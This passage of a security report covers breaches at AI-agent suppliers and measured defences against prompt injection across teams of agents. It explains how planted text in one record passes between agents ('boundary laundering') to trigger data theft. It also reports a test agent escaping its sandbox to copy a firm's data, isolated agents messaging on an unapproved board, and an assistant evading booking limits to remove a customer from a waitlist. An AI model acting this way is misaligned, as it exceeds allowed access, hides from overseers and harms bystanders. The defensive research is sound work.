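Of these breaches, Composio's most resembles a compromise spreading through a fleet. A monitoring agent usually has little power, since its job is to watch and report. But other systems acted on what this one passed to them, as the invented coding agent acted on requests from the help desk. Composio does not explain whether the attacker steered the monitoring agent with planted text or exploited an ordinary software flaw. The breach would confirm what the experiments found about agents that trust each other only if the attacker used planted text. The investigation was still going on when Composio published this account.

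A breach at a shared provider can disrupt even companies whose data the attacker never touched. On 23 May Composio deleted every customer key created before the previous night, and products that still used an old key stopped working. According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first indicated that Hatz was not affected, but late on 23 May it recommended that all users replace their keys and reset their connected accounts. Hatz switched off all its Composio connections. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports no effect on the company's own systems, but Hyperagent still had to protect its customers' accounts.

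### What limited the damage

Some of these breaches contain a comparison that comes close to an experiment, because the same attacker got different amounts from different targets.

Vercel let customers mark environment variables as sensitive, and it stored those variables in a form that nobody could read back. The intruder decrypted unmarked variables, but Vercel has found no evidence that anyone read the marked ones. Both kinds were in the same company's systems during the same attack, so the intruder's skill cannot explain the difference. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the marked variables went unread, and the customers who used the mark may have been more careful in other ways. But the storage method is a known way to prevent such reading, and Vercel responded by making new variables sensitive by default, so protecting them no longer depends on each customer choosing to mark them.

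The software company Elastic used Drift and investigated even though no one had told it that it was affected. It found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that the attacker might have read one mailbox connected to Drift. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker could open only the mailboxes that a company had specifically connected. This limit kept Elastic's loss to one mailbox. But that mailbox held a few emails in which customers had sent what looked like working credentials, and Elastic had to warn them.

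Elastic does not explain why the attacker did not get its Salesforce data. It may never have connected Salesforce to Drift, a control may have blocked the attacker, or the attacker may not have tried. Other companies would draw a different lesson from each explanation, so this half of the comparison is of little use.

The login-software company Okta reported that attackers stole the tokens connecting Drift to its customer database and tried to use them, but failed because of limits on where the tokens worked. Okta lost no data even though the tokens were stolen from a weak supplier. This is direct evidence against the simple form of the weakest-link claim, although Okta sells products for enforcing such limits and so had a commercial reason to tell the story.

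Mintlify, a company with an agent that works in Slack, lost less through Composio because it managed its own connections to the code-hosting services GitHub and GitLab. About 99% of the connections that leaked from Composio were to GitHub, so this choice may have spared Mintlify's customers the most common kind of loss. Other companies should not necessarily keep their connections in-house, because a company that stores its own tokens carelessly still has a weak point, even if it no longer shares one with other companies.

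Google told CyberScoop that the Drift attacks stopped when Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. By then the attacker had been exporting data for at least ten days.

### Whether agents only inherit old risks

The attackers in the Context.ai and Salesloft breaches stole tokens that would have worked just as well if the products had contained no AI. Nobody has reported that an attacker tricked an agent at either company. Jaime Blasco, the technical head of Nudge Security, told The Hacker News that "none of this required a novel AI attack technique."

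Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, draws the general conclusion that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a better model with little access. If this is right, a company should worry about its agents for the same reasons it worries about any other program with powerful credentials.

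A breach at Klue in June 2026 supports the argument because it followed the same pattern without depending on anything an agent did. Klue sells information about business competitors, and its customers connect it to Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, reported in a *Cybersecurity Alert* that attackers got into Klue's systems with a stolen credential for a service account (an account that a program uses). They took customers' OAuth tokens and copied Salesforce data in bulk with automated scripts. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that they were affected, including the security companies BeyondTrust, Huntress and Recorded Future, whose own expertise did not protect them from a breach at a supplier that held their tokens.

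The agent in the Drift case looks unnecessary to the breach by the test that Yang and colleagues propose. A program with the same tokens but no chat agent could have led to the same kind of breach, as the Klue case shows.

Agents may make the old risk larger. A program that only displays calendar appointments needs permission to read a calendar, whereas an agent that acts in several applications needs permission to change things in all of them. Blasco made this point too, saying that agent platforms hold many wide-ranging grants and usually belong to young companies without mature security programmes. But Klue also held tokens for many services, and none of these reports compares the permissions of agents with those of ordinary software, so the claim is plausible but unquantified.

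Composio fits the argument less well, because the attacker entered through an agent and then used the automation behind it. In *The Composio breach*, a post for the security vendor P0 Security, Brazill still blames the broad authority of Composio's internal systems rather than the agents. That fairly explains why the attacker got so far, but it is still unknown whether an agent's readiness to follow instructions helped the attacker get in.

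The strongest evidence against the argument that agents only inherit risks comes from tests rather than breaches. In one test, AppOmni used a support ticket to get one ServiceNow agent to recruit another. AppOmni stole no token, and the agents used only access they were supposed to have. This can be called a confused deputy, which is an old term, but an ordinary ticket system with the same access would not have been vulnerable, because it would have stored the ticket's text without acting on it.

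None of the breaches described here is a clear case of prompt injection. Attackers may not bother with it while tokens are easy to steal, or victims may find it harder to notice. Google could give Drift's customers a list of the attacker's internet addresses and program names to search for in their logs. The same search would miss an agent following a planted instruction, because the agent works from its usual address with its own credentials. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that these attacks are rare. A company that treated the inheritance argument as complete would secure its tokens but overlook the sales department's mail reader.

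### When the AI is the attacker

In two October 2026 incidents, AI agents were the attackers and the weak point was ordinary, poorly protected business software, so neither is an example of a weak agent.

WorkOS makes login systems for other companies' products. On 30 October it noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer database and traced them to an internal tool for its sales and support teams. Three days later, in *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS reported that the intruder had used an AI-assisted attack program, and discussed the rise of such attacks. Four days after that, it published a correction, *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), which reported that a security researcher had been testing an AI agent's hacking ability when the agent got out of its isolated environment and reached WorkOS by accident. The researcher came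 forward, gave evidence that an outside forensics firm checked, and confirmed deleting the data.

According to WorkOS, the tool was open to the internet by mistake, accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines, and set no limit on the number of requests, and nobody noticed the agent for five days. An employee spotted the heavy traffic only after the agent had finished copying records in bulk. The tool is a clear example of a weakest link, because WorkOS had already moved most of its other internal tools to a platform with better protection. It also combined data from several systems. The intruder got contact details, account histories and summaries of conversations with customers, but did not get into the login service that WorkOS sells.

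The accident also weakens Florêncio and Herley's argument that unprofitable targets are safe, because the agent that reached WorkOS did not need to make a profit and its owner had not chosen the target.

In the other case, a startup called Cathedral announced on 26 October that its agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents came in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT, and did not attack the Claude models. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirms access to a limited set of systems but says the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

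The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the implications for national security and did not disclose all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Neither has named the software or the flaws. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the business software. If so, the 12 hours cover only the route that worked, and the attackers turned to a weaker part after a stronger one held, as the weakest-link claim predicts. The weakest part determined whether they got in, but it gave them only limited access to what Anthropic had.

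In November, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis blamed an attack by AI agents for exposing the names, scrambled passwords and live tokens of all its users, according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026).

A map of connections can also be wrong if agents cross the boundaries set for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. A map of the intended set-up would have shown no connections between them, but a shared board allows about 1.4 million, counting each direction separately. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they are a poor guide to how office assistants behave, but the case shows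 that deliberately designed isolation can fail.

### Weak agents that leave no report

These reports cannot show by themselves that weak agents and suppliers are very dangerous. Every breach in them started with something weak, but nobody writes an incident report about a weak agent that did not lead to a breach.

Vercel says that the compromise of Context.ai's OAuth app potentially affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Suppose there were 300 such users, and only the Vercel employee's grant led to a serious loss. The chance of a loss from one exposed grant would then be 1 in 300, but a reader of incident reports would see one grant and one breach. If ten other organisations also lost data and either kept quiet or never noticed, the public record would look the same, but the chance would be 11 in 300, or about 4%.

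Incident reports leave out weak agents that caused no harm, which makes the danger look greater than it is, and thefts that nobody detected, which makes it look smaller. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Elastic had received no warning and found its exposed mailbox only because it went looking. Context.ai missed the theft of its tokens for about a month, even with an outside firm investigating. Companies with smaller security teams have presumably missed more.

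The companies that do publish are also unusual because they had customers to notify. Vercel, Salesloft, Composio, Klue and WorkOS all sell software to other businesses and held information about them. A manufacturer whose unapproved agent leaks the company's product plans may have no customers to warn. Incident reports will therefore include many cases like Drift, in which one supplier's tokens give access to hundreds of companies' systems, and few in which one department's agent misleads another's, even if the second kind is more common.

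Early reports need particular caution. Vercel found more affected accounts after its first count, Google widened the scope of the Drift attack within two days, and WorkOS learned that what looked like an attacker was a runaway test. The WorkOS correction came only because a researcher chose to admit responsibility. Otherwise the incident would probably have stayed on record as a malicious attack.

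Reports of failed attacks would help most in judging how often a weak link leads to a loss. Okta's account of the stolen tokens that did not work is one of the few, and Okta can use it to sell its products. Most companies have no such reason to announce that someone stole a key but could not access anything with it.

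## Defences: what has been tested and what rests on advice

Attackers stole Okta's tokens but got nothing, because Okta had already restricted where the tokens worked. Companies can add defences at several points, from when an employee connects an agent to the clean-up after a breach, but the evidence for them is uneven. The advice to list agents, vet plugins and standardise settings comes mostly from experts, with a few incidents to support it. Researchers have measured the effects of narrowing permissions and isolating untrusted text, but only on test tasks, and they have tested clean-up after a breach least of all.

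### Finding and registering agents

Administrators can find many agents by listing the OAuth grants staff have given to outside apps, scanning laptops for known agent programs, and looking for access keys that nobody claims. They then enter each agent in a register that lists the person responsible for it, its task, its model and plugins, its credentials, the agents it exchanges text with, and a date by which somebody must renew or remove it.

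Every search misses some agents. An agent that logs in with an employee's saved password, for example, holds no grant and looks like the employee. Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many agents are missing. Suppose the list of grants shows 60 agents and the laptop scan finds 40, with 20 agents on both lists. The scan found a third of the agents known from the grants. If it also found a third of all agents, the company has about 120, of which 40 are still unknown. The estimate is too high if many agents run only in the cloud, where a laptop scan can't find them, and too low if both searches miss some kinds of agent.

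The case for registers rests on expert opinion and common sense. Unlike a list of suppliers, a list of grants would have included the Context.ai connection at Vercel, but nobody knows whether Vercel would have acted on it. In the four-agent calculation, one unrecorded connection made the wrong repair look best. There is little experimental evidence on how agents join a fleet or how a company removes them, because nearly all the experiments that Yang and colleagues reviewed kept the set of agents fixed.

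### Vetting plugins and fixing their versions

A reviewer checks who publishes a plugin, what its instructions and scripts do, and which permissions it needs. The company then records a hash of the reviewed version, a short fingerprint computed from the plugin's files that changes if anyone alters them. The agent loads the plugin only if the fingerprint matches, so it does not load a harmful update published after the review.

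This does not work for a plugin that runs on someone else's server, because the company can check whether the plugin's description has changed but not whether the maker has replaced the program behind it.

A plugin pinned to one version keeps its old flaws until somebody reviews the update. If a company uses 200 plugins that each update once a month, and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 67 hours a month. Allowing fewer plugins is the obvious way to save time. Scanners can help reviewers decide which plugins to look at first, but they disagree so much that a clean result from one is weak evidence of safety.

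Those scanner comparisons measure detection, but nobody seems to have measured whether companies that vet plugins lose less. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies argue from an invented scenario. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust what it reports. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Vetting might not prevent this, since the tool could have been sound when the company reviewed it. The damage is large because the agent has the power to change contracts and approve payments.

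### One enforced baseline of settings

A baseline is a set of minimum settings for every agent. It might require an agent to write only to named folders, run its tools in an isolated container, and exchange text only with agents on an approved list. Software enforces the baseline by blocking any agent that departs from it, so security does not depend on every department remembering the rules. Vercel similarly made new variables protected by default.

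In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. A baseline that limited the agent to the folders that patches change would have blocked the deletion, no matter who asked for it.

There is one good measurement of a single setting's effect. When the researchers made OpenClaw run its tools in a container, the *AgentWorm* attack never succeeded. But a baseline of minimum settings for each agent does not catch pairs of agents that are harmful in combination. Both agents in the sales department could meet the baseline and still send out the contracts, unless it also covers which agents may read each other's files.

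The main drawback of the baseline is that it blocks some work. If each of 50 agents independently has a 10% chance of needing an exception, the chance that none does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so almost every such fleet will have some. Exceptions let weak agents back in. Giving each exception an owner and an end date keeps them from piling up.

### A credential for one agent and one task

With a separate, short-lived credential, a service can tell from each request who asked, which agent is acting, for what purpose and until when. Suppose an account manager asks an orchestrator to draft a reminder about one customer's unpaid invoices:

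1. The account manager logs in. The company's identity service gives the orchestrator a token that names the manager as the person who asked and the orchestrator as the agent acting. For 30 minutes, the token allows reading this customer's records and saving draft emails.
2. The orchestrator needs an invoice agent to look up the amounts. It presents its token to the identity service and requests a narrower one for that agent.
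3. The identity service issues a token that names the manager, the orchestrator and the invoice agent, in that order. It allows only reading this customer's invoices, and only for five minutes.
4. The invoice agent presents the token to the billing database. The database checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request, then returns the invoices and logs all three names.
5. The token expires. If the invoice agent needs more, the orchestrator has to request another.

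Much of this disappears if five agents share one permanent token:

| | Separate token for the task | One token shared by five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The account manager | Unknown |
| Which agent acts | The invoice agent, for the orchestrator | Any of the five |
| For what | Reading one customer's invoices | Everything that any of the five needs |
| Until when | Five minutes from now | Until somebody revokes it |
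| Effect of revoking it | One task stops | All five agents stop |

The last row matters in an emergency because an administrator who is unsure whether an agent is compromised will hesitate to stop it if doing so also stops four others.

OAuth has a procedure for the second step, called token exchange. It can record the chain of acting parties and restrict who may act for whom, but *Bounded Agents* points out that it does not make each token narrower than the one before. The company's own software has to do that. In the scheme that *Bounded Agents* proposes, a scope S has four parts: the resources R an agent may use, the actions A it may take, the classes of data D it may see, and the combinations of actions X it must not perform. The new token's scope combines the parent's scope with that of the agent's role:

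S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The orchestrator may read this customer's invoices and contracts, and the invoice agent's role lets it read and change any customer's invoices. The only permission they share is to read this customer's invoices. Prohibitions, by contrast, add up, so no agent can drop one it has inherited.

Expiry limits how long a stolen access token works. A token that lasted an hour would have been useless to someone who stole it from Context.ai in March and tried it in April. But many apps also store a refresh token, which they use to get a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who steals the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until somebody revokes it.

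Narrow tokens do not stop an attacker from misusing what the task allows. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. The scheme therefore also forbids certain combinations of actions, and checks each request against what the agent has already done in the session.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga) assumed the model had already been fooled and tested these checks by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted instructions, the success rate of data thefts fell from 75–100% to zero. The checks also stopped all 544 attempted data thefts in another collection, InjecAgent. A further check, which compares each action with the declared task, lowered the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and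 of manipulated actions from 90.5% to 12.1%. The checks took a fraction of a millisecond but reduced the agents' usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

This is stronger evidence than a test in which the model might have refused anyway. But the guarantee covers only combinations that someone has thought to forbid, and forbidding a dangerous combination can also block legitimate work. For example, the sales department's file sender has the job of reading contracts and sending them to people outside the company. Banning that combination would stop the theft, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job. The department needs a rule about who can receive the contracts. Such a rule requires checking the details of each request, which *Bounded Agents* leaves to other software.

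### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Another approach accepts that planted text will fool the model and limits what the text can cause. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build such an agent:

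| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong item, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Get a wrong yes or no for that document |
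| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Change the values the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program in advance | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

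Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten imagined products and discuss the trade-offs, but they do not measure attack rates. They acknowledge that the patterns work by making agents less general. For example, an agent that must fix its plan in advance can't follow up on something it discovers halfway through.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-tested design of this kind. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a policy. If the user asks for today's schedule to be emailed to the boss, the privileged model writes a program that reads the calendar, formats the entries, and sends them to the boss's address. An instruction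 planted in a calendar entry can alter the text of that email but cannot make the program send a second one.

### Protected agents that fail together

CaMeL protects a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team of agents is safe if every member uses it. They built a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. They told the team to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants on Slack. One database record contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

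The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the record as untrusted data, and their plans did not change. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats the orchestrator's requests as its user's instructions. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

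Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for cases where one agent builds another's instructions out of untrusted data. They prove that if a team has at least two agents and any tool returns untrusted data, some ordinary request will cause this. The proof assumes only that agents can use one tool's result in their next call, which is most of what makes them useful. It is the clearest confirmation so far that a fleet can be unsafe even when each agent in it is safe.

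Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction, which may not depend on anything a tool returned, and data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never processes. The orchestrator would write "send the provided content to the recipient" as the instruction and pass the summary separately as data.

They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% represents about nine attacks, all of which succeeded through boundary laundering. The hole that the proof exposes is therefore real. Attacks written for single agents seldom exploit it, but an attacker who knew about it would presumably succeed more often.

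Multi-CaMeL works only where agents form a tree, with each agent taking instructions from one parent. It does not cover agents that share a folder, like those in the sales department, or agents that message each other as equals.

### Security gained and usefulness lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while performing comparably on ordinary tasks. Later tests support the security claim better than the performance claim. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points with CaMeL and less than one point more with multi-CaMeL. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data.

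In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tried to keep more of the agent's flexibility. Their agent can change its plan as it goes, but it never holds sensitive data or acts directly. When it reads an invoice, a gateway stores the original and returns a reference number with a short summary. To send the invoice, the agent submits a request. A policy engine approves the exact request, including the recipient, and a separate program called the executor checks the approval before fetching and sending the invoice. If a fooled agent changes the recipient after approval, the executor refuses to send it.

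With GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, the defence lowered successful attacks on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.6%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%. In a test of leaks inside teams of agents, the share of cases in which sensitive data appeared in messages between agents fell from 92.7% to 0.2%. The summaries are a compromise because they can include up to 512 characters of a text field. The model may therefore still read a planted instruction, and a policy that allows too many recipients would let the resulting request through.

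The newest comparison, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), wrote fresh attack cases instead of relying on an existing benchmark. It also tested PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions. This table puts the results side by side:

| Design | Attacks that succeed without it | Attacks that succeed with it | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer |
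| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% | 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer |
| SecureClaw | 31.5% | 0.6% | 9.3 points fewer |
| Checks in *Bounded Agents* (data theft only) | 75–100% | 0% | 8.6 to 13.9 points fewer |
| CaMeL, fresh attacks | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% completed |
| PromptArmor, fresh attacks | 17.5% | 7.5% | 90% completed |

The rows come from different models, tasks and attacks, so readers can't use them to rank the designs. For the two CaMeL designs in the top rows, even the attacks and the ordinary tasks come from different test sets.

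In the last two rows, the filter, PromptArmor, completed more than three times as many tasks as CaMeL, which would lead many companies to choose it. The difference in security may be due to chance, since all the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a test of 40 cases with one successful attack against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. But an attacker can keep rewording a message until the filter misses it, whereas CaMeL's protection does not depend on recognising an attack. A filter may be enough for an agent that drafts replies for a person to send, but it is a poor defence on its own for an agent that makes payments.

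Low attack success rates for new models on well-known tests may show mainly that the tests are old. Without any defence, Peters-Gill and colleagues' attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, which would leave CaMeL almost nothing to prevent. *The Devil is in the Context* likewise found no successful attacks when it tested a recent model on cases from the older benchmark, but the same model failed in 17.5% of the fresh cases.

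CaMeL also has gaps in what it tracks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that can reveal whether a bank balance is high. Put simply, the program starts with a public note saying "rich" and crosses it out if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the note stays unchanged. CaMeL therefore still treats the note as public and lets the program send an email because of it, even though the note now reveals that the balance is high. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

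Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that closes such gaps, and checked the proofs by computer. Their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It was about as useful as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's usefulness on these tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues kept them off throughout, so their figures understate how much full protection reduces usefulness.

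Running costs rise as well, though for most companies the unfinished tasks will cost more than the computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that for the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an unprotected agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that output rose about 35-fold across 17 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, but the total bill for CaMeL was only $5.40.

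### Monitoring, revocation and repair

A monitor that watches one agent can miss an attack that passes through three agents. The mail reader's summary and the file sender's email each look normal, and only someone who sees both, in order, can tell that a stranger's request led to the email. Yang and colleagues also note that a monitor covering the whole fleet often has to work from brief logs, while one beside a single agent can read everything that agent receives. Timing matters as much, since blocking a message before another agent stores it is far easier than undoing what the stored copy has caused.

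Companies often add a human approval step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* adds that a task shared among five agents can produce five approval requests, and that a label like "Update customer record" may hide a direct change to a live database. These are plausible warnings rather than measurements. They suggest requiring approval only for a few important actions and showing the reviewer the exact recipient or amount.

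Once a company suspects an agent, it has to do more than switch it off. After the theft in the sales department, a full repair would go roughly like this:

1. Stop the mail reader and the file sender, and revoke their tokens along with any issued to sub-agents.
2. Find everything the two agents wrote since the stranger's email arrived, including summaries, memories and files.
3. Find which other agents read that material, and what they wrote or did afterwards.
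4. Delete the planted text or restore clean copies.
5. Replace any password or key that appeared in the stolen contracts.
6. Restart the agents and repeat the attack to check that it now fails.

The second and third steps are practical only if the company has recorded who wrote each file and what it was based on. Without such records, the company has to either search everything or wipe the whole fleet's shared memory.

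Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery." They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment, and that only 16 of the 44 evaluations they examined tested a defence as well as an attack. Some actions cannot be undone. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case reported by ABC News, in which an assistant asked to book gym classes got around the booking limits and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not put the customer back, and a stolen contract is harder to recover than a place on a waiting list.

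### Five questions for any defence

Yang and colleagues propose judging every defence by five questions. Here they are, applied to two of the defences above:

| Question | Short-lived token for one task | CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Path:** which route to harm does it block? | Use of permissions outside the task | Outside text that adds actions to an agent's plan |
| **Observation:** what can it see? | Each request to a service | Where each value in one agent's program came from |
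| **Intervention:** what can it change, and when? | It refuses a request before it runs | It fixes the plan before the agent reads anything |
| **Trust:** what must stay sound? | The identity service and the services that check tokens | The interpreter, and whoever gives the agent instructions |
| **Recovery:** what can it repair afterwards? | Access ends by itself, but the damage remains | Nothing |

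The fourth row shows the weakness that Peters-Gill and colleagues found, because in a team the "whoever" may be an agent passing on a stranger's text. A company that buys both defences still cannot answer the last question.

### Frameworks and official guidance

Many companies will follow a published framework rather than work through the research. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, from March 2026, scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit known for its top-ten lists of software risks, scored highest overall, at 65.3%. That score is for all the initiative's work, including its top ten for agents. OWASP also scored highest on design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office scored highest on developing and operating agents. Across all 16 frameworks, coverage was weakest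 on unpredictable agent behaviour and data leaks.

The 65.3% score for OWASP's initiative is weaker than it sounds, because it equals an average of 1.96 out of 3, just under the study's minimum expected score of 2. If the scale starts at 1, a framework that covered none of the threats would still get 33%, and OWASP's initiative would be about 48% of the way from no coverage to full coverage. That would also explain how a score of 65.3% fits with the study's finding that no framework covers most of any category.

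The list of threats is another weak point, because a language model generated about 1,700 candidates and one certified professional did the first review. More importantly, the scores measure whether a framework mentions a threat, not whether companies that follow the framework suffer fewer breaches.

Government guidance is newer and less complete than it sounds. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six agencies' joint guidance on 1 May. Under the guidance, organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should manage them within existing security programmes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice reprinted by New Business, adds that companies should start small and have a response plan for agents that fail or get out of control.

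"Low-risk" is hard to apply to a fleet of agents. Summarising customers' mail was the way into the sales department, and it looks like a low-risk task. The advice makes more sense if a company judges an agent's risk by what an attacker could reach from it.

The US standards agency, NIST, has not yet produced a guide, but a company can stop sharing permanent keys without waiting for a standard. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew over 600 formal responses. NIST still invites comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and offers a summary there of those received ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page now uses for AI). In a related post, NIST cautions against falling back on outdated practices while standards catch up, and notes that many of the problems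 have existed in identity systems for decades.

### Do bans drive agents into hiding?

Strict rules may backfire. If a company bans unapproved agents, some staff will use them anyway and hide them more carefully. The company then has fewer agents but knows less about the ones that remain.

Whether a ban on agents is worse than a quick review depends on how many people comply. Suppose 100 employees want an agent, and a hidden agent has a 20% yearly chance of compromise while a registered one has 2%. If 50 employees respond to a ban by connecting an agent secretly, attackers compromise ten agents a year on average. If the company instead offers a quick review, and 70 employees register their agents while 30 run them unregistered, the average is 7.4. But if the ban stops 80 of the 100, its average falls to four. With these numbers, the ban leads to fewer compromises whenever fewer than 37 people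 would get around it, not counting the value of the work the agents would have done.

Enforcement changes that number more than wording does. An administrator can block staff from granting access to outside apps. A determined employee can still give an agent a password or run it on a private laptop, but that takes more effort, and most people who want help with their calendar will probably use an approved assistant if there is a decent one. Nobody seems to have compared companies that ban agents with companies that offer approved ones, so the objection and the reply both rest on judgement. The two policies also work well together. A company can use a technical block on unknown apps and review new ones in days instead of months.

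### Is a central gateway just a bigger target?

Several of these defences send every request through one place, such as an identity service or SecureClaw's gateway. An attacker who takes it over may get access to everything at once, and if it breaks down, every agent stops. Attackers have targeted one such service, Composio, which held the keys for many companies' agents.

The tests don't cover attacks on the control software itself, because they assume it is secure. *Bounded Agents* assumes that no attacker can compromise the policy software. Ma and Schmid state that their guarantees do not hold if the gateway or the executor is compromised. Yang and colleagues point to a similar risk in monitoring, since a wider view of the fleet also concentrates sensitive information and control.

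A gateway can be much simpler than an agent. SecureClaw's gateway writes its summaries by fixed rules, without a language model, so it does not follow instructions planted in text. It can still have ordinary software flaws, but engineers have decades of practice in finding those.

Moving every agent's key into one gateway reduces the average number of stolen keys only if the gateway is less likely to be compromised than each agent. Suppose 50 agents each hold one key and each has a 0.5% chance of compromise a year. Attackers then steal 0.25 keys a year on average. If a gateway with a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise holds all 50 keys instead, the average falls to 0.05, but there is now a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing all 50 together. Without the gateway, that loss would be practically impossible if the agents' risks were independent.

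A company that could not survive that loss can divide the risk by running separate gateways for payments and customer records. It can also replace permanent keys with tokens that expire in minutes, so that a stolen copy of the store is soon worthless. It also has to decide in advance what happens when a gateway fails. Agents that make payments should stop, but those that only read public information can probably carry on without it.
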